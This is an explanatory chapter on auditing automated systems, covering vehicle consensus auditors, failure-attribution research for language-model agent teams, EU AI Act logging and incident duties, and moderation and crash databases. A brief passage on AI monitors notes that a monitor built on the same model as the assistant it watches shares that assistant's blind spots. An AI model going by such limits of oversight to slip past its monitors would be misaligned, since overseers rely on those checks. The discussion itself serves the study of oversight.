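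The framework has no independent measurement of the pedestrian's position. It rewards agreement, which is a good guide to accuracy only if most systems are right. Suppose two vehicles make similar mistakes and report 400 and 420, while the third correctly reports 600. The mean is 473, and the correct vehicle is the furthest from it, so its score falls. If the score falls to 0.5 and the vehicles make the same reports again, the estimate becomes 448, which is further from the truth. The median, 420, is no better. To break this cycle, the auditor needs evidence from outside the group, such as a roadside camera or measurements taken after a crash.

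Vehicles with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes, as are a monitor and an assistant built on the same model. Suppose each of three cars mistakes a red light for green once in 100 times. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong at the same time only about three times in 10,000. If all three run the same perception model and fail on the same scenes, the majority will be wrong once in 100 times, and the auditor will find no discrepancy because the three records agree. Cars from one manufacturer may well share a model, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement between a car and an unrelated camera.

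### An estimate, a correction and a finding of responsibility

The framework combines a best estimate of the facts, a live correction to the vehicles, and material for a finding of responsibility. People should keep these outputs separate because they have different standards of success.

An investigator looking for the best estimate can take days, request more evidence and report a range. A moving car has to respond in a fraction of a second, and acting on the best estimate may not be safest. If reports of a pedestrian's position range from 400 to 650, a car designed to be cautious would treat the whole stretch as occupied and brake. Averaging the reports hides their disagreement, which is itself a reason to slow down.

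An auditor that sends corrections is also an enforcer and can contribute to an accident. If car 3 had replaced its own correct perception with 550 and then hit the pedestrian, the investigators would have to examine the auditor as well as the vehicles. The data store would show what the framework sent, but each car's own recorder should also record separately what the car perceived and what it received from the auditor.

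San Miguel and colleagues describe the framework as a decision-support system for insurance experts. It shows what each vehicle was doing and perceiving, but leaves people to decide who was at fault. This caution is warranted, even though CSIRO's catalogue credits the auditor with identifying liability. Car 1's lower score means only that its report was far from the average. It doesn't show whether a sensor was dirty or the software was faulty, or whether the error was related to the crash.

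### Which agent made the decisive mistake?

Researchers have since tried to automate more of the investigation for teams of language-model agents. In *failure attribution*, they use a model to identify which agent and which step caused a task to fail, based on the task's log. This resembles the auditor's task because the log combines the work of several agents, although those agents usually belong to one system.

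Most of this work uses Who&When, a benchmark from 2025 with 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from automatically assembled teams and average about nine steps. The other 58 come mostly from a longer-running, hand-designed team and average about 52 steps, according to Luo, Ling and Fang (2026), in *CoLFA*. Human experts marked the responsible agent and the *decisive error* in each run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the definition as a counterfactual:

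decisive step = the earliest step i such that correcting step i would turn the failure into a success.

The experts applied this definition by reading the logs and reaching a consensus. They did not rerun the tasks with the step corrected.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents that had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that are furthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ended up in the final answer. The misreading was the decisive error, although the wrong answer became visible only later. To find it, a reader has to compare one agent's output with the next agent's interpretation of it, which is also how the bank found its missing incomes.

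Early methods were poor at this. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, a model that read the whole log in one prompt found the exact step less often than random choice on the short logs. Results improved considerably in 2026. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models with simple prompts, while Liao and colleagues and Guo and colleagues built methods that trace how errors spread from step to step:

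| Method | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Long logs: right agent | Long logs: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Early method, whole log in one prompt | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 with a simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Error tracing with GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
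| Checks on how agents use information (Guo and colleagues) | 66.7% | 54.0% | 58.6% | 31.0% |

Small differences in the table mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so a single long log changes the long-log score by 3.6 points. Another method, described in *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of all 184 runs and the right step in 52.7 per cent. The step it chose was within three steps of the marked one in 71.7 per cent of runs, but this figure overstates the method's usefulness because three steps either way can cover most of a nine-step log.

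Some of the remaining error may arise because models hold information that their answers don't convey. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of small models, and the probes identified the correct step far more often than the models' answers did. For one model with seven billion parameters, the best prompt found the right step in 14 per cent of short logs, and the probe found it in 48 per cent. However, the probes were trained on the experts' labels and may partly have learned the experts' habits.

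### Planted errors are easier to find

*Who&When Pro* plants the errors, so no expert has to judge where a failure began. Its makers replay a successful run exactly up to some point and then insert a mistake. They built 12,326 failed runs this way. Deng and colleagues found the exact step where the failure began in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300, against 52.7 per cent on Who&When.

The higher score doesn't mean that models are nearly ready to investigate real incidents. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 runs by one agent team, the inserted step was the only one in the logs that did not match the coordinating agent's own list of instructions. They removed this clue to the answer before testing.

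Their method still worked much better on planted errors. It flags an agent's decision if the agent appears to have misused the information it received. Of the decisions it flagged, 59.5 per cent were the decisive step in that same team's planted failures, compared with 11.9 per cent in the natural failures in Who&When. An auditor that treated every flag as proof of fault would be wrong about seven times in eight on the natural failures.

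Attribution also takes more computation when logs are long. Luo and colleagues' method traces the hand-overs between agents back from the final answer, so the model reads only the relevant steps in detail. They tested it on a second collection of 1,140 failures, averaging 156 steps, which *LongRCA Bench* describes as observed rather than planted. Across both collections, the method was slightly more accurate than the best rival and used 66 to 90 per cent fewer tokens.

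### When experts disagree about the culprit

A model can lose marks on Who&When for a reasonable answer. *DoVer* (2025) re-examined the labels and found that uncertainty about them was a major reason models and annotators disagreed. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes a run in which the error is labelled at step 4, where a web-browsing agent returned only a page of search results. The agent later repeated the same useless actions even after receiving better instructions, and this arguably did more to make the task fail.

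*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts independently examined 289 logs and explained every choice. They disagreed about which step was at fault in up to about 60 per cent of cases. Some disagreements came from different ideas of how to do the task. For example, an expert who thought the agents should have searched the web first might blame their decision to write a program, while another found that decision acceptable. The paper concludes that it is often wrong to assume that only one step can be blamed, and that models do much better when they may offer several explanations. This is persuasive for disputes about strategy, but rerunning the task can settle disputes about what would have happened after a correction.

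Missing records cause some of the uncertainty. Who&When stores what the agents wrote but not everything they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged that at least 21 per cent of Who&When's cases cannot be attributed reliably for this reason. They collected 220 failures with full inputs, outputs and system descriptions. Given these records and the correct answer to the task, an automated investigator named the right agent in 65.9 per cent of cases and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Without the inputs and system descriptions, it named the right step in about 17 per cent.

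Chen and colleagues also use a different rule for assigning fault. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, assigned to check facts, lets it through. Correcting the invention would have saved the task, so under the Who&When definition the first agent made the decisive error. Chen and colleagues blame the checker, because the team could still have recovered until the checker failed to do its job. Both rules are defensible, but they assign fault to different agents for the same log. A high score on either benchmark therefore partly reflects how well a model has learned that benchmark's rule.

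### Running the failure again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that investigators reading a finished log cannot tell a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. They want them to restore the system to an earlier moment, change only the suspected cause and let the system continue.

This works only if the restored system matches the original, so investigators have to measure whether it does. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states lacked the current position in the random-number sequence that determined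 the failures. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The task's final result was the same throughout, so checking only that would have missed the problem.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses reruns to score a model that investigates failures. The model reads the log of a failed office task and replaces one action. The software restores the state just before that action, and the original agent continues from there five times with the new action. It also continues five times with the old action, since it might succeed on a second attempt without the change. If the agent succeeds four times with the new action and once with the old one, the model earns 60 points.

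The best of 13 recent models scored 51.3 points on 62 failures averaging 66 steps. No difference between any two models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons. All 13 models failed on the same five cases. The test measures whether a model can rescue a task, and it used a simulated online shop and fairly small agents. Canale and Soulis point out that the action that rescues a task need not be the one that first went wrong. For example, a driver can avoid a crash by braking for a car that has run a red light, but the other driver still caused the danger.

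Canale and Soulis also asked five models to supervise runs as they happened. Each model could replace one action before an irreversible step such as a refund, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards, but it did 14.5 points worse at preventing the same failures. The Fujitsu framework assigns both jobs to one system, and an operator who has tested that system on only one job knows little about how well it does the other.

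### From cause to liability

Even a perfect rerun may reveal more than one cause. In the bank's case, the income reader sent a list of monthly amounts, and the loan model treated the list as zero. The loan model would have had an income to assess if the income reader had sent a single average or if the loan model had accepted lists. If either change would have led to an approval, both companies' systems made a decisive error, and the rule that picks the earliest one would assign the fault to the income reader only because it acted first.

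*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes dividing blame among faults using *Shapley values*. The method corrects the faults in every possible order and averages how much each correction improves the result. In the bank's case, whichever correction comes first gets all the credit and the second adds nothing, so the income reader and the loan model each receive half the blame.

This describes each fault's effect on the outcome, but a court could divide the loss differently. If the contract required the income company to send a single number, that company alone broke it. If the contract allowed either format and the bank had promised to test the connection, the bank may be responsible, although neither decisive error was in software it had written. An investigator needs the contracts, specifications and test plans to settle this. Operators can make this easier by writing down in advance which component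 must check what.

Liability also falls on people and organisations rather than on software agents. If one company runs all the agents, a victim seeking compensation may not care which one failed. But if the agents come from different companies, blaming the wrong agent can make the wrong company pay. At Deng and colleagues' accuracy of 72.3 per cent, an automated system would identify the wrong agent in more than a quarter of failures. A developer can tolerate that error rate, because the next step is to try a repair and see whether it works, but it is far too high for deciding who pays compensation.

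The errors may also favour one side. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested automated judges on a coarser question, which included whether a failed programming task was the agent's fault or the result of a defect in the task. The best judge, which could run code and tests, agreed with people at 0.833 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. People agreed with one another at 0.929. Weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's own failures to the task. If an insurer used such a judge to settle claims, the companies that supply agents would benefit from its mistakes at their customers' expense. An insurer would therefore need to know which side a judge's errors favour, as well as how many it makes.

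## What oversight bodies can see across operators

A regulator with figures from many companies can detect unfair treatment that no single company has enough cases to establish. Suppose 20 banks use the same loan model, and in one quarter each decides on 500 applications from people under 30 and 500 from older people. Each bank approves 54 per cent of the younger applicants and 58 per cent of the older ones. Using the standard approximation, a single bank's 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying gap runs from 2 points in favour of younger applicants to 10 points against them, so chance could explain its figures. Combining the banks' figures gives 10,000 decisions in each group and narrows the interval to between 2.6 and 5.4 points against younger applicants.

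The regulator would need only four numbers from each bank: applications and approvals for each age group. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not require banks to send them. Its main duties apply to *high-risk* systems. These include CV-sorting software and credit scoring that can deny people a loan, according to the European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as these. AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, can also count as high-risk. National *market surveillance authorities* enforce most of the rules.

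### What the law requires a log to hold

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's official online text, requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must include events that help people notice when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and it must support the provider's monitoring after sale and the operator's monitoring in use.

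The article specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. If a police camera system matches a passer-by with a photograph of a wanted man, for example, the log must show when the search began and ended, which database the system searched, the image that produced the match, and who checked the result. An investigator could learn a good deal about a wrongful stop from these details. But the log need only include images that led to a match, so an authority could not use that minimum to calculate what percentage of the people scanned in each ethnic group were flagged.

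For a loan model, the provider has to decide which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention the income figure, the score or the loan officer's action, although the bank's investigator needed such details to trace the missing incomes. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* criticises current logging practice for usually recording inputs, outputs, timestamps, model versions and errors, but not two causes of many serious failures: confusion over who was supposed to do what, and human oversight that existed only on paper. A log might show that a loan officer confirmed a refusal, for example, but not that the officer had no time to read the file.

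### Who keeps the logs and who can demand them

Whoever controls the logs must keep them. Article 19, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, sets this duty for the provider, and Article 26 sets it for the operator. The loan model's logs will normally be held by the bank if the model runs on the bank's own servers, or by the provider if it runs on the provider's. Whichever of them controls the logs must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, in particular data-protection law, provides otherwise.

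The six-month minimum is too short for monitoring equal opportunity, which requires waiting until borrowers repay or default. An authority could argue that the "appropriate" period for a loan model is longer, but the article gives no figure above the minimum.

The Act does not require anyone to send logs to an authority routinely. Under Article 21, a provider must give a competent authority access to the logs it controls if the authority requests them and explains why. The European Commission's *Article 26* states that operators must cooperate with authorities. An authority that has no reason to suspect the loan model may therefore never look at its logs, and the four-point gap gives a single bank little reason to alert the authority.

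*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave stronger powers to the European Commission's AI Office. The Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can demand information, enter business premises, copy records and require explanations. It can also order a company to retain any data needed to check compliance. Such an order would have come too late for the crash data stored in George McGee's Tesla, but it might have protected the copy on Tesla's server.

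The AI Office has no such authority over a bank's own credit scoring, which national supervisors still oversee. A national equality body that suspects discrimination can request documents under Article 77. Since the amendment, it has to send the request to the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or operator where necessary. The equality body can still use any power it has under other laws to ask the company directly.

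### Monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from operators, and the analysis must cover interactions with other AI systems where relevant. A provider that did this thoroughly could have found the fault between the income reader and the loan model. It could also pool the figures from all 20 banks if they agreed to supply them.

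An authority can examine a provider's monitoring plan, because the plan is part of the system's technical documentation. The provider keeps the results, however, and Article 72 does not require it to report them regularly. The Commission was originally going to impose a standard template for the plan. In 2026 the European Union replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers could adapt the plan to their own organisations. The change will make monitoring harder to compare across providers.

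Serious incidents are the exception, because the provider has to report them without being asked. The Act counts an incident as serious if it leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is normally due within 15 days of the provider or operator becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

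According to VDE, a German technology association, an operator that discovers the incident must tell the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If the operator can't reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the operator instead, according to the text quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The provider then has to investigate. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authority. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, whether or not it has acted. The Commission will therefore be able to compare incidents across companies and countries.

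That comparison can include only incidents that somebody has recognised. A robot dropping a patient is obvious, but the loan model's four-point gap, which might breach discrimination law, would go unnoticed until somebody had counted thousands of decisions. The reports are also limited because, for medical devices and for providers in Annex III fields that already have equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Other harms are reported under the existing duties, so the Commission has to combine several sources to get a full count.

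The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025. It published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Under the draft, if an incident has no clear location, as with many online harms, the provider should use the operator's place of business as the location, according to Freshfields, another law firm.

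### The postponement of 2026

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The original date for Annex III uses such as credit scoring was 2 August 2026, and the date for AI in Annex I products was a year later. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports the final vote in June for a postponement, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The amended dates are:

| Duty | Annex III uses, such as credit scoring | AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices |
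|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Keep logs and give authorities access (Articles 19, 21 and 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor after sale and report serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | Not postponed | Not postponed |

Articles 72 and 73, in the bottom row, have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But they concern high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the two articles seem unlikely to bind any system before December 2027.

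Even then, many systems will stay outside the Act, because high-risk systems already on the market when the new rules start are exempt until somebody significantly changes their design. The exemption covers the type of system rather than each copy. A provider that sold the loan model to one bank in 2026 could sell the same version to 19 more in 2028 without the logging duty applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Most loan models eventually need retraining, so the effect of the exemption will depend on what regulators count as a significant change.

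The amendment moved machinery, which may include some care robots, out of the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must write equivalent rules into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Cars were already outside most of the Act, so a collision between automated vehicles would not normally trigger a report under Article 73.

The stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies reasonably complained that they could hardly comply with detailed duties before the details were settled. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real, because they only give Brussels more time. The delay also disadvantages people refused a loan in 2026 or 2027, since the logs that would help them challenge the decision may not exist.

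### A common format for logs

The logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is one of those missing pieces. It describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems, along with an *information model*, a shared way of organising the entries, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. National standards bodies voted on a draft between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2026) shows. The standard had reached the final-draft stage by June and was still there in September.

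The related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was less advanced. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard supplies most of the technical content, and the European one connects it to the Act. A company that follows such a European standard gains a *presumption of conformity*: authorities assume it has met the corresponding legal requirement unless they find otherwise. The presumption takes effect only after the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal.

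A shared format would make the authority's work much easier. If each of the 20 banks used its own codes for "refused", "referred to a loan officer" and "withdrawn", somebody would have to translate them before comparing approval rates, and a translation mistake could create a false gap. But the standard will not require anyone to send logs to the authority, and two companies can still record different things in the same field.

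### A public record of moderation decisions

The EU already collects individual content moderation decisions from many companies in a common format. Under the Digital Services Act, large online platforms must explain each decision to remove or restrict content and send these *statements of reasons* to a public database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. Each record includes the legal or contractual ground for the decision and whether the platform used automation to detect the content and to decide on it.

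The fairness monitor described earlier, written in RTLola, now has a version that can read this database. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present it as a tool for people without monitoring expertise. The user selects a data source and writes or edits a fairness check. The tool then plots the results as the data arrive and marks each breach with a red bar.

The volume of records is a practical obstacle. Instagram sends roughly 5.5 million a day, according to Baumeister and colleagues, and the tool took 1 hour 51 minutes to fetch those for 26 November 2025 in pages of 1,000. One of the team's checks needed only 378,449 of them. When the database filtered the records before sending them, loading took about 8 minutes. Almost all of the time saved came from fetching 93 per cent fewer records, so a check that needed most of the data would gain little.

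The main text attributes this test's 5.5 million records to Instagram, but the appendix labels that set "all" and the smaller one "instagram", so the larger figure may cover several platforms. The time saved is the same either way, and even the slow version fetched one day's records in under two hours, which is fast enough for daily monitoring.

### Google Play at the weekend

Baumeister and colleagues used the tool to examine moderation decisions by Google Play, Google's app store, in December 2025. They calculated the daily share of decisions that were automated, by the language of the content. The share for Italian and English stayed above 90 per cent all month. For German it varied widely, often falling below 80 per cent on weekdays and coming close to 100 per cent at weekends.

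This is an achievement for outside monitoring because nobody had to request the records from Google or wait for a complaint, and the pattern is regular enough to justify asking the company about it. The same tool can also compare platforms. Another of the team's checks plots the use of automation at TikTok, Shopify, eBay and the price-comparison site Idealo.

The weekend pattern does not show that Google moderated German content differently by machine on Saturdays and Sundays. Suppose automated systems make 400 decisions about German content every day, and human moderators make another 100 on weekdays but only 5 at weekends:

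| | Automated decisions | Human decisions | Automated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| Weekend day | 400 | 5 | 99% |

The share rises by 19 points at weekends because people have gone home. Whether this hurts anyone depends on what happens to their cases. If the cases wait until Monday, the main harm is delay. If an automated system decides them instead, the decisions may be worse. The share alone isn't enough to tell which is happening, but the daily number of automated decisions would help, because it would rise at weekends if the system were deciding those cases.

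Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the language differences may reflect a shortage of fluent human moderators and too much reliance on automation. Their figures support this only weakly. English has one of the highest automated shares, yet Google should find it easier to hire moderators who read English than German. German content might instead include more cases that need human judgement, such as legal complaints. The paper doesn't report how many decisions the shares are based on, so small daily totals could also explain some of the variation in German.

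A high share of automated decisions does not mean that moderation is poor. Software may be more consistent than people at removing obvious spam but worse at recognising satire. To judge quality, a regulator would need to know how often each kind of decision was wrong, for example from a sample that independent reviewers had checked in each language.

The database also leaves out content that a platform examined and allowed, or never noticed. If a platform ignored threats written in Maltese, it would submit few records of Maltese content, and the database would show no sign of a problem. The automated share describes the decisions that platforms reported, so it cannot show how likely a given post is to be removed.

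Other researchers cannot fully repeat the language analysis from the published code, because the appendix prints the program for the COMPAS data instead. Platforms can label a decision in the database as fully automated, partially automated or not automated, and the share of automated decisions depends on how the missing program counts the partially automated ones.

Another check has a similar problem. The paper describes it as measuring the delay between content being created and moderated, but the published code compares the date a restriction took effect with the date of the database record, which measures how late the platform reported its decision. Reporting delay is also worth monitoring, because a daily chart is incomplete until the slowest platform has submitted its records.

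### When platforms describe their own decisions

The platforms write these records themselves. If moderators at two platforms approve hundreds of automated suggestions an hour without reading them, one platform might record the decisions as human and the other as partially automated. The second would then appear to rely more on software, even though both work the same way. A common format does not remove this problem, because each company still decides how to fill in the field.

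Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci published an audit of the database in 2025. They examined 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU had submitted during the first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. A considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. They partly blamed the database's structure, which did not fully suit what the platforms had to report. In a 2024 study of 131 million records, Rishabh Kaushal and colleagues found some gains in transparency but also faulted the structure, which they thought left platforms too much discretion.

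Both studies used data from 2023, so the platforms may have improved since. The basic weakness remains, but the Commission could check the records against copies held elsewhere, as researchers did with the logs of AI agents. Platforms must also send the statement of reasons to the user whose content they restricted, so the Commission could ask a sample of users for their copies. If many of the decisions in those copies were missing from the database, or described differently there, the platform would have to explain why.

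### Counting crashes without counting miles

Vehicle crashes seem easier to compare across companies than automated decisions, because a crash is a more definite event. In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes of automated vehicles and of cars with driver assistance. The order applied if the system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so a company was not exempt from reporting if its system had switched off just before impact.

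NHTSA's first release of data, in June 2022, covered about ten months and listed 392 crashes of cars with driver assistance. Tesla accounted for 273 and Honda for 90. NHTSA warned against using these totals to compare companies, and the number of cars on the road shows one reason. The agency was then investigating Tesla's Autopilot in about 830,000 cars, while Honda put its own cars with driver assistance at about six million:

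| | Reported crashes | Cars with the system | Reported crashes per 100,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 273 | 830,000 | 33 |
| Honda | 90 | 6,000,000 | 1.5 |

Adjusting for the number of cars widens the difference from a factor of 3 to a factor of 22, but this does not show that Tesla's system was more dangerous. Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, as McGee's did, while Honda depended largely on what customers told it. If Honda heard about only one relevant crash in ten, its true rate would be 15 per 100,000 cars and the factor would fall to about 2. Tesla drivers may also have used the system for more miles or on different roads. A fair comparison requires knowing how far people drove with the system switched on (the *exposure*), which the order did not require companies to report.

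A company that monitors its vehicles closely can look worse than one that monitors them poorly, because it detects more crashes. Regulators could reduce this effect by requiring companies to report the miles driven and meet a minimum standard for detecting crashes. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has published its miles voluntarily, so researchers can calculate its crash rates. They still have to be careful when comparing these rates with those of human drivers, who don't report every minor collision.

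Changes to the reporting rules can also look like changes in safety. A 2025 amendment removed from the order some driver-assistance crashes whose only reportable feature was that a vehicle needed towing. A fall in reported crashes afterwards would partly result from the new rule. Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold some details as confidential, so the agency may be able to investigate a pattern that researchers cannot see.

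### A continuous view of lending

Of these sources, only the moderation database gives an oversight body a continuous view across companies. It receives ordinary decisions as well as disastrous ones, so a regulator can notice a change before anyone complains, but it contains only what the platforms choose to write. Article 73 reports and US crash reports reach the authorities only after an incident, although a report about a minor crash may help to prevent a fatal one. Logs under Article 12 and the provider's monitoring under Article 72 will also be continuous, but companies will hold the records and an authority will see them only when it asks.

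How easily a national authority can compare the 20 banks will depend largely on where the loan model runs. If the provider hosts it, the provider will have the logs of all 20,000 decisions. From December 2027, the authority could then use a single reasoned request to get enough data to find the four-point gap, provided the logs include each applicant's age. If each bank runs its own copy, the authority will have to get records from all 20 banks and combine them. It should then compare age groups within each bank before averaging the results, to avoid Simpson's paradox.

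## Privacy costs and ways to reduce them

A bank that compares approval rates by age already has the data, because every loan application includes a date of birth. To compare ethnic groups, most banks would first have to ask applicants their ethnicity, which has nothing to do with the loan. The bank would then hold a list of its customers by ethnicity, which an employee could misuse or a thief could steal. But without such data, it is very hard to show that the bank refuses one group more often.

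Recorders have a similar problem. The draft standard from Winfield and colleagues has optional fields for sound clips from a robot's microphones and images from its cameras. In a patient's home, these could capture the patient undressing, or a visitor who never agreed to be recorded.

Pooling logs can reveal things that no single log contains. Suppose a driverless taxi records that it takes somebody from a particular address to a hospital every Tuesday, and a care robot at that address records that a resident skips meals every Wednesday. Each record alone has many possible explanations, but an auditor that combined them could guess that the resident is having chemotherapy.

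### Purpose, minimisation and retention

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts monitoring that uses personal data. Under *purpose limitation*, an organisation must collect personal data for a stated purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. *Data minimisation* means collecting only what that purpose requires, and *storage limitation* means keeping the data in identifiable form no longer than necessary.

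Data minimisation is difficult to apply to a recorder, because an operator could argue that any data might matter after an accident. It is better to state a narrow purpose, such as investigating injuries and complaints, and check whether each type of data serves it. Joint positions and decision codes clearly do. A camera image every ten seconds may, since it can show where the patient was standing. Continuous sound from the living room would be much harder to justify.

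Data-protection law can override the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that authorities must also treat the logs they obtain from providers as confidential.

The general data protection rules may become looser. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on a separate "data omnibus". According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), it would weaken data protection and make more personal data available for training AI.

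### The exception for detecting bias

The GDPR bars organisations from using *special categories* of data, which include ethnicity, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and sex are not on the list, so a bank can compare male with female applicants, or younger with older ones, under the ordinary rules.

The AI Act's exception for finding and correcting bias originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. Since the 2026 amendment, Article 4a, reproduced in the European Union's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, also covers operators of high-risk systems, and providers and operators of other AI systems and models. The European Union explains in the amendment's recitals that operators can cause bias too, and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk class, such as some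 tools for assessing permit applications. The change matters for the loan model because the bank sees all the applicants, whom the provider may never see.

The use of the data must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits reuse by technical means and protects the data with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
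- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

For operators, and for systems outside the high-risk class, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities had recommended in a joint opinion of January 2026 that such use remain strictly necessary and clearly defined in scope.

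A monitor that only counts decisions can meet these conditions fairly easily, because it can delete each applicant's ethnicity as soon as it has updated the totals. Synthetic data would not be a substitute, because it cannot show how the bank treated real applicants. Meeting the conditions is harder for a monitor of equalized odds, which must store each person's group until the outcome is known, and that may take years. The deletion rule also seems to have been written for a single correction, and it is less clear how it applies to a monitor that runs indefinitely.

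The ban on sharing limits comparisons across companies, since the 20 banks could not use this exception to send individual ethnicity records to the model's provider. They could probably still send totals for large groups, because a figure such as 540 approvals out of 1,000 does not reveal information about any one applicant.

Article 4a allows operators to look for bias but does not require it, so a bank that prefers not to know can leave the question off its form. Applicants can also decline to answer, and those who decline may differ from those who answer.

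Some organisations avoid asking by guessing ethnicity from surnames and addresses. Wrong guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a bank approves 60 per cent of one ethnic group and 52 per cent of another of the same size, and the software puts a random 20 per cent of each group in the other:

- first group as labelled: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 52 = 58.4 per cent
- second group as labelled: 0.8 × 52 + 0.2 × 60 = 53.6 per cent

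The real gap is eight points but the measured gap is 4.8, so a bank with a five-point limit would find no breach. Guessing ethnicity may not avoid the legal restrictions either, because an inferred ethnicity can itself count as sensitive data.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

A court may stop an operator from deleting records that it has promised to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that she wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement. Her concern was fair, since people who use a chatbot to get round a newspaper's paywall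 may be more likely to delete the conversation.

OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order to preserve them covered the free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most business use through its programming interface, but not the Enterprise and education versions. It did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their conversations. The company kept the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

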